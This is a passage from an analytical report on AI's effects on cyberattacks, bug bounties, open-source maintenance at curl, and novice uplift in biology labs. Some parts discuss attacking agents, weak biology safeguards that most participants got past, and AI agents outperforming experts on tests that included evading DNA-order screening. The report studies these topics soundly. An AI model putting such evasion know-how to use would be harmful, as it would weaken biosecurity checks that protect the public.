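The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. An agent tries everything without stopping, so it can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be quieter.

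This matches the NCSC's forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. Attackers who can get in through an old weakness have little need for a new one, which helps explain why, three weeks earlier, experts hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the enormous number of flaws software makers were fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

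More attacks don't necessarily mean more attackers. If 100 criminals each attack 10 companies a month and agents let each of them attack 50, the number of attacks rises from 1,000 to 5,000 with no new attackers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, the attack software that the NCSC sees most often, so some of its users were probably already skilled.

Some evidence suggests that less skilled people are doing more. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing Anthropic's data on misuse, warns companies that less capable attackers may now work above their expected level. The careless attacker who broke into at least 14 companies fits that description. Such cases show that amateurs can carry out break-ins that used to take more skill, but not how many of them do. These cases also involve routine break-ins, and there is much less evidence that amateur criminals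 are discovering new flaws.

### Ability, earnings and control

The ability to find vulnerabilities has spread, but the ability to produce reports has spread further, so the number of reports overstates the change. Microsoft now pays more outside researchers than it did a year earlier, and people without security training can get a working exploit from an agent. But if most of the automated reports Google receives are false, many people who can run an agent can't tell whether it has found anything.

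Earnings have probably become more unequal. Companies cut rewards for routine flaws and raised some of the largest ones, and OpenAI also raised its top reward, as Pogorelec reported. The likely winners are hunters who can demonstrate a complete attack, understand how a business works or already have a good record. This roughly matches Ide and Talamàs' model, which predicts that when capable agents work alone, the most skilled hunters gain and competent, ordinary ones lose. But the total amount of money is still growing, so AI has not ended the trade.

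Control is where independent researchers have lost the most. They never had much, since Google reserves the right to cancel its open-source program at any time and to decide whether to pay for any report. But researchers could once respond by taking their skills elsewhere. Now AI companies decide who may use the best tools, and software companies can run those tools on their own code before outsiders see it. Google stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching Chrome users this way in May alone. Open-weight models help independent researchers get around the limits on access, but they don't stop software companies from checking their own code first.

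### Earnings data the platforms could publish

HackerOne, Google and Microsoft could each publish anonymized earnings for the same group of bug hunters in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Readers could then tell whether established hunters earned less or beginners pulled down the average. The figures should include people who stopped earning and list individuals separately from companies.

Hunters would also have to report their hours and AI bills. A hunter whose bounties rose from $50,000 to $63,000 would have matched HackerOne's 26% growth, but would be worse off if they spent $18,000 on tokens to find the extra bugs.

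If income moved to companies and to individuals who spend heavily on computing, the data would support the view that automation favors capital. If first-time hunters without a security background earned a growing share of income, even after paying for their tokens, amateurs would be gaining. A shift toward people who prove impact, supply repairs or find business logic flaws would suggest that scarcity had moved to the next step of the work. The platforms could distinguish that shift from an advantage for hunters who are already famous by comparing what newcomers and established hunters earn for reports of the same type and severity.

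## Has AI strengthened or burdened open-source maintainers?

Bug hunters and their AI agents send many of their reports to open-source maintainers. At curl, a program and code library for moving data over the internet, AI first burdened the maintainers with reports of flaws that didn't exist. About a year later, they received so many reports of real flaws that they took a month off from reading them, though curl has become safer in the process.

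Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, estimates that it has 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other internet-connected devices. He worked on it as a hobby for 23 years before it became his full-time job in 2019. In 2025 curl's security team had seven members, some of whom might have had only three hours a week to work on it.

### From invented flaws to real ones

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. Of the first 477, about 15% described real vulnerabilities and 65% described nothing wrong at all, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report in minutes. Language models made bad reports look good. In May 2025, someone reported a flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a newer standard for web traffic, and included the output of a debugging tool as proof. The report named a function that curl doesn't have, and the output was fake. Stenberg wasted far too much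 time on it, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

Fewer than one in 20 reports to curl was real that year. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, banned offenders and ridiculed them in public, but people lied on the form or opened new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). The bounty had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. curl also left HackerOne's platform but returned a month later, still without offering rewards. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called leaving a mistake.

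curl may have been unlucky. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node.js.

The same technology was already useful to people who worked with the team. In October 2025, the maintainers finished reviewing 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real and the team fixed them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Aisle's engineers have since brought their total to 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, and have themselves written several dozen changes to curl. By comparison, the most successful bounty hunter had earned rewards for 25 reports in five and a half years.

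Around March 2026, reports of invented flaws practically stopped. Models had become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were detailed and accurate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he was working more than ever as the reports kept coming, and that his wife was worried about his hours for the first time.

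The team then refused all vulnerability reports during July, except those from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but they got seven in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

The relief didn't last. Since October 26, curl has asked people to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Nobody had paid for reports since January, and every recent report had involved AI.

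### One in five or nine in ten

Stenberg accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview on curl but never received access. Someone with access ran the scan instead and sent a report on May 6. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behavior that curl's documentation already described. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing".

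Sixteen days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported results for more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

One reason for the difference is that years of automated testing and several AI tools had already removed most of curl's easy-to-find flaws. Another is that Anthropic's 90.6% covers only findings that the model rated high or critical.

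But the main reason may be that security firms and maintainers have different standards for what counts as a real finding. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug exists, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it because it falls outside what the software is supposed to protect against. Maintainers judge a finding by whether the bug puts any of their users at risk.

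A later batch of reports shows how much this matters. In November, Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects that sign up, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Counting every real bug, 41 of the 45 reports were right, or 91%, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Counting only vulnerabilities, five were right, or 11%. (curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.)

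Stenberg's May verdict on Mythos now looks premature. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed because it depends on so many conditions. Even so, the team shortened its release schedule by two weeks to release the fix, along with fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

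### Reports and repairs

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what has happened to its findings in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the figures from May, which can be compared with the current count.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
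| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over 164 days, the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

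The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are duplicates or describe bugs that nobody needs to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, and only 217 fixes. VulnCheck, itself a security company, also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws didn't matter much, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

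In May, Anthropic said that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported, so this average probably leaves out those still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. The table uses those figures to estimate the work created by the reports curl receives, at one a day, and by Anthropic's reports.

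| | Three people, 30 minutes each | Four people, three hours each |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |
| A week of reports to curl | 10.5 hours | 84 hours |
| The 5,087 reports Anthropic has sent | 7,600 hours | 61,000 hours |
| All 37,966 possible vulnerabilities | 57,000 hours | 456,000 hours |

At 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need 4 to 34 years to check the reports that Anthropic has sent, and 32 to 253 years to check everything its models have found. These estimates cover only triage, not writing patches. They may be too high for projects other than curl, because the typical open-source project has only one maintainer, and a report that comes with a working demonstration is quicker to check.

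Anthropic's reports average seven or eight for each of the 680 projects that received them. A lone volunteer who has three hours a week and spends 30 minutes to three hours on each report would need between one and eight weeks to check that many. That is manageable once, but much harder if other companies and bug hunters are sending reports at the same time.

### Patches from strangers

AI also helps amateurs write code for projects they know little about. They usually submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. Stenberg said in January 2026 that pull requests hadn't become a problem for curl. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. Vulnerability reports are harder to filter, because no standard test can show whether a reported vulnerability is real.

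Few small projects have that many checks, and passing tests doesn't show that a change is worth having. Suppose a maintainer can review ten pull requests a week and receives eight. AI then makes them so easy to write that 80 arrive. If the maintainer picks ten at random, a careful newcomer who was once certain to get a review now has a one in eight chance. The effort of writing a patch used to discourage people who didn't care much about the project, and it no longer does. In a comment on Brockmeier's article, willy points out that a student who wants a programming job may gain far more from AI-assisted contributions than the tokens cost.

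Some projects have responded by restricting who can contribute or what they can submit. In January 2026, tldraw, which makes drawing software for developers, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, limited AI-assisted pull requests to problems its maintainers had already agreed to address. Rules like these save reviewers' time, but a project that turns away strangers may have trouble finding its next maintainers. curl is still attracting new people. Of the 43 people who wrote code for its September release, 29 had never contributed code to it before.

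Copying a whole project has also become cheap. In November 2026, a version of curl appeared in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Its makers said their agents had written it in a little over three weeks for $8,600. In that time, the curl team fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still had. Stenberg has a stake in curl, but he makes a good argument that the agents succeeded only because they had curl's code, documentation and thousands of tests to work from. Someone with $8,600 can now produce a program like curl, but users also need someone to keep fixing it for years.

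### Users who never visit

The economics paper *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes how AI could hurt maintainers even if nobody sends them a bad report. In vibe coding, a person tells an AI agent what a program should do, and the agent chooses open-source libraries and writes the program. The person may never learn a library's name, read its documentation or report a bug. Many maintainers depend on users' attention to bring them customers, sponsors or a reputation that helps them get work.

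Suppose 100,000 people a month visit a library's website and one in 1,000 buys a $50 support plan, which brings in $5,000. AI then doubles the number of people using the library, but 70% of them work through an agent and never visit the site. The site now gets 60,000 visitors and brings in $3,000, 40% less than before.

In the paper's model, AI also makes software cheaper to build, which benefits everyone, including people who write open-source code. But if maintainers earn money only from people who use their software directly, the loss of income eventually outweighs this gain. Fewer people then share their work, the quality of shared software falls, and agents have less to build on.

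The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption about income. The assumption fits maintainers who sell extras through a website better than it fits curl, which relies on support contracts and sponsors, or maintainers whose employers pay for the work. AI companies could also pay for the libraries their agents choose, which would restore some of the income even if the visitors didn't return.

curl's break in July gives some evidence about a different source of income. If maintainers' time has become the scarce input, companies that depend on curl should be willing to pay for it. The team stopped handling vulnerability reports for everyone except paying customers, which gave worried companies a good reason to sign up. None did. Stenberg concludes that they weren't worried. A month may also be too short for a large company to approve a contract, and the team gave only about two weeks' notice.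 Still, demand for the maintainers' work had at least doubled in a year, and withholding it brought in no new customers.

### Cash, credits and who chooses

AI companies have added to maintainers' work, but they have also offered help. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations before it announced its $35 million fund, and technology companies have put up $12.5 million in grants for the same purpose. The $35 million consists of credits for using Claude, which can't pay anyone's wages. The same amount in cash would pay 233 developers $150,000 each for a year. Stenberg has asked companies for money to hire more developers. Two new sponsors each gave curl $1,000 a month, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

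Credits are still worth having if AI saves maintainers enough time. curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to review pull requests, and Stenberg says the code the team accepts would be worse without the tools. They can detect when a comment doesn't match the code beneath it, or check code for a system the team has no way to run. AI is also getting better at writing patches. In February, Stenberg said AI-written patches were never good. By November, a few from OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, though most fixes still took human effort.

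Maintainers have limited say in who gets this help. Anthropic is starting its fund with a few large grants to organizations that assist maintainers, and it chooses both the recipients and the projects that can join OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) asks for established projects that many people depend on, normally excludes new ones, and describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since more reports would add to an overwhelmed volunteer's workload, but it means the scans go to the projects that are coping best.

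Projects can leave OSS Scanner at any time, and Stenberg says curl may do so if the findings stay this trivial. But projects can't stop other people from scanning their code, because anyone may read it. They also can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if curl, for example, refuses to list a real one in the public catalog, someone else can get it listed through an appeals process.

### Safer software, tired maintainers

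More people can now find flaws and write plausible patches. Outsiders who couldn't have found a vulnerability in curl before can now do so, and a small team can examine its own code more thoroughly. This is good for the billions of people who use the software.

People who check and repair software are now in short supply, as the third view predicts, but maintainers' earnings haven't kept up with their workload, at least at curl. The project used to receive a fifth of what the Internet Bug Bounty paid for each rewarded flaw, and it gave up that income when it stopped offering rewards.

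Control is more evenly divided in open-source maintenance than in bug hunting. Maintainers still decide what goes into the official version, and curl's maintainers have shown that they can stop accepting reports for a month. AI companies decide which projects get free scans and credits. Neither group can control how many reports other people send.

For now, AI has probably strengthened open-source software and burdened the people who maintain it. The burden may be temporary if the reports mostly describe old flaws, which maintainers need to fix only once. Stenberg noticed that bugs in curl became harder to find after the first AI scans, but the number of reports kept growing as models improved.

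### Counting repairs and resignations

Time to patch would show whether maintainers are catching up, as long as it includes unpatched flaws. If maintainers fix four of ten flaws in two weeks and the other six are still open after five months, the average for the fixed flaws is two weeks, even though most of the flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic could publish the share of flaws patched within 30, 90 and 180 days of each report, separated by severity and by whether anyone reviewed the report before sending it. If unreviewed reports took much longer to resolve, sending them would mostly move work from Anthropic to volunteers.

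Maintainer turnover would show strain that patch counts miss. A project might fix every flaw on time for a year and then lose the two people who did the work. Researchers could compare projects that received many AI reports with similar ones that received few, and count how many experienced maintainers left and how many newcomers stayed long enough to replace them. They would also need to ask maintainers about their hours and pay. If the projects with many reports fixed more flaws, and their maintainers didn't leave more often or work longer hours, AI would have strengthened the maintainers as well as the software.

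## Can novices now do expert biology and chemistry?

In biology and chemistry, someone still has to do the experiment, whereas an agent can find a software flaw, write the exploit and test it on a single computer. Novices using AI can now answer laboratory questions that many specialists get wrong, and a general-purpose model can design new proteins. But in the largest trial to put novices in a real laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many finished the work, although the trial used models from mid-2025.

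### Questions that stump virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Götting and colleagues, who created the test, found that the leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the virologists' own specialties.

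Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cited that result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and tested whether novices could make use of such models. They measured uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance. Ten people without a science background took written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer computer task each, with or without AI.

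On the virology test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, compared with 31% for experts. Experts still did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong.

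The comparison with experts is also a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much more time. An expert using AI might have scored highest. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, reaching up to 49% in molecular biology, so many novices would have done better to copy the model's answer.

AI didn't help with one long virology task, in which every participant received the most important research paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that AI helps novices largely by finding the right information.

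Earlier models helped less. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved their answers about biological threats only slightly, if at all. Newer models score higher on tests of biology knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that Sol beat every model the nonprofit had previously tested on three of its four tests.

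Choosing the next experiment is harder for AI than answering a question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they knew enough to choose better. An experienced biologist can give such hints, but a novice usually doesn't know what the agent has overlooked.

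### Designing proteins

A protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell, can be the starting point for a drug or a diagnostic test. Biologists usually design such proteins with specialized AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design them with reasoning and code.

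GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind five targets. Specialized models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava on the laboratory tests. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a 19% success rate. The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others.

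A low success rate matters less if tests are cheap. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, someone who tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. If each has a 19% chance, testing 11 gives about the same odds.

OpenAI had more success when it started from proteins that already worked. GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound.

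OpenAI's newest internal model also beats RFdiffusion on a computer test of protein design, 43.7% to 27.8%, though laboratory experiments haven't confirmed this. If experiments do confirm it, designers may no longer need some of the specialized software. They would still need a laboratory and someone who knows which target is worth binding. Turning a protein that binds into a medicine that is safe and works in patients would also take much more work.

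### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work with 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant lab experience. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half were in biology-related fields, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

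Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the staff could not advise them. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

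The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who completed the study | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

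When Hong and colleagues counted every participant, AI made no significant difference to the main result (first row) or to any single task. The difference in the last row is statistically significant, but that comparison excludes 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions. It is also one of several comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck.

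Other results also suggested that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except finishing the DNA assembly.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

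### How much help the trial could have missed

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main comparison is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the other group's. They make a tenfold improvement very unlikely but can't exclude a doubling.

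Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, a difference large enough to detect with 150 participants. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a smaller difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

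After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, though the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

The AI group's success rate is less uncertain than the difference between the groups. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, so probably no more than about 13% of similar people would finish under the same conditions. However much AI helped in 2025, it didn't make most novices competent at this work within eight weeks.

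### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The usual explanation for such results is tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, not reading, so a novice can still get stuck when using a model trained on the literature. Yet more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a mentor or AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be much harder, because it depends on avoiding contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

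In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a person can learn to use a pipette or keep samples sterile within weeks, even without supervision, while learning to work out why an experiment has failed in an unfamiliar way takes years of practice. They warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because some dangerous projects don't need the skills that take years to learn.

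A second look at Hong's data suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Before assembling DNA, participants had to pick the right pieces from a list, a computer task that needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) read the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people used in their last attempt.

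Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, the total would have been about 25 instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in carrying it out.

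Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could show more uplift. But 17 of the 29 who had a correct plan still didn't get a correct result, so better advice alone wouldn't have been enough for most of them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This would fit Autor's expectation that AI mainly helps people who already have a foundation. Hong and colleagues saw no clear sign of this advantage in the cell-growing task, but their participants were all fairly inexperienced, so the trial was a poor test of it.

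### Equipment, materials and suppliers

The trial also gave participants a building, instruments and a stock of materials, all of which an amateur would have to find. Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show whether anyone could set up a working laboratory.

Amateurs can do some real biology without an institution. Jia and colleagues mention community laboratories and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Chemistry is harder to do at home because of toxic fumes, fire risk and waste. The nearest instrument that could confirm the product may also belong to a university that doesn't let outsiders use it.

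Suppliers can also refuse to sell. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. A university's purchasing office can answer questions about an order more easily than someone working in a garage, so these checks probably restrict honest amateurs more than honest professionals.

Controls on information and materials restrict governments least. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that concludes such controls may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state. A state can train its own staff and make its own materials. AI may also weaken the screening of DNA orders. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have done better than the median expert on tests that included evading this screening.

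### Laboratories that take requests

If a machine does the experiment, an amateur no longer needs manual skill or a well-equipped lab of their own. In 2023, researchers connected language models to chemistry software and laboratory robots. Such systems still depend on people. The agent in *LabEvolver* (2026), for example, learns from its own experiments but relies on skills and safety rules that people designed, which may limit it when it faces an unfamiliar operation or a new kind of failure.

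AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, is more ambitious. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language. Agents then search the literature, choose materials, plan the work, write code for the instruments, and revise the plan based on the results. AutoDNA works with more than 20 types of instruments and has made DNA with yields similar to experts', according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). In one demonstration, it used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read the data back without error (江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*).

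A run that long needs extremely reliable equipment. If one operation in 10,000 failed and each failure stopped the run, only about 32% of runs would finish without help. With one failure in 100,000, about 89% would.

People had to build and configure AutoDNA's laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some results (Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The demonstrations involved DNA and RNA but, unlike Hong's trial, no living cells. The *Nature* paper doesn't show that a novice could use the system for difficult work. Other automated laboratories also need people, as the title of one article suggests (Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

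AutoDNA has therefore moved the expertise from the person who wants the experiment to the people who run the laboratory. If such laboratories sell their services, an amateur could pay a fee instead of spending years in training. The fee would depend mostly on how many customers share the equipment. Suppose an automated laboratory costs $2 million, lasts five years and needs $300,000 a year in staff, for a total of $700,000 a year. Each experiment would cost $100 plus materials if the laboratory did 7,000 a year, but $1,000 plus materials if it did only 700.

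At $100 a test, an amateur could check 20 protein designs for $2,000, while a drug company with $2 million could check 20,000. For a threshold task, such as finding any protein that binds well enough for a simple test kit, the amateur may need no more than 20, but the company would almost certainly win a race to patent the best drug. An automated laboratory could therefore bring more people into biology and still increase the advantage of having more money when the reward goes to whoever runs the most experiments.

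The laboratory's owner would also decide whom to serve, because instruments, unlike an open-weight model, can't be downloaded. Owners have a good reason to refuse some requests, since an experiment could be dangerous. AutoDNA simulates the instrument code before running it, which can catch steps in the wrong order but doesn't show whether the experiment is dangerous. Turner wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments and record who authorized them. A careful owner might well accept requests only from institutions, as Anthropic does for exploit writing.

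### Risk thresholds and sudden jumps

AI developers promise stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability, called risk thresholds. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level in 2025, partly because novices using it had done notably better in trials about acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic still restricts biology questions, which implies that it still considers the risk serious.

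The evidence doesn't show that a novice could act on such advice. Restricting it can still be reasonable, because answering a dangerous question could contribute to many deaths, which is far worse than delaying a scientist by blocking a harmless one. But the safeguards in use in 2025 stopped few people. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

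Test scores may also fail to predict a sudden change. Suppose a project depends on five decisions, and any wrong decision ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 60% of the time gets all five right in 8% of projects, and one that gets each right 90% of the time does so in 59%. The score on a knowledge test would rise by half, while the chance of a workable plan would rise more than sevenfold.

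Bench work limits how much of that jump would appear in practice. If only 41% of people with a workable plan can carry it out, the share who finish rises from 3% to 24%. An automated laboratory that did the manual steps reliably would remove much of this limit, so tests of models alone could miss a change caused by better laboratory automation.

Trials with people are also slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their explanation in November. By then, the models most participants had used were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do.

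### Knowledge has spread further than results

People who can't run an experiment can now get good answers about how to run one, and can ask a general-purpose model for a protein design. The ability to get results has spread much less. Novices can learn basic laboratory work in weeks, with or without AI, but few could finish a demanding series of tasks with 2025 models.

There is little evidence yet on who earns more. If designs become cheap, laboratories that can test them will probably charge more or get more work, at least until automation adds capacity. That would fit the view that scarcity moves to the next step. Biologists who mainly advise others could lose income, while those who can choose a good experiment and make it work should be safer. A survey of working scientists offers some indirect support. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026)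 describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which finds that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Control is more centralized in biology and chemistry than in security research. An independent bug hunter whom Anthropic turns away can rent an open-weight model and keep working. An amateur biologist can also get advice from an open-weight model, but still depends on suppliers and the owners of lab instruments.

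### A trial with current models

A new trial could use models from late 2026 and harmless tasks from biology and chemistry, such as growing cells and making a common compound pure enough to pass an outside test. It would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

One group would have only the internet, another would also have AI, and a third would have AI and a budget to spend at an automated laboratory. Within each group, half the participants would have no biology or chemistry training and half would have a degree. Participants would have to order their own materials from ordinary suppliers, and the researchers would record every refusal.

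If untrained people with AI finished about as often as graduates without it, expert laboratory work would have spread to amateurs. If AI helped only the graduates, training would still matter, though people might need less of it than before. If untrained people succeeded only with the automated laboratory, people could buy the skill instead of learning it. Giving some people in the third group $500 and others $50,000 would then show how much more people can do with the extra money.

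## Who gained when AI took over other expert work?

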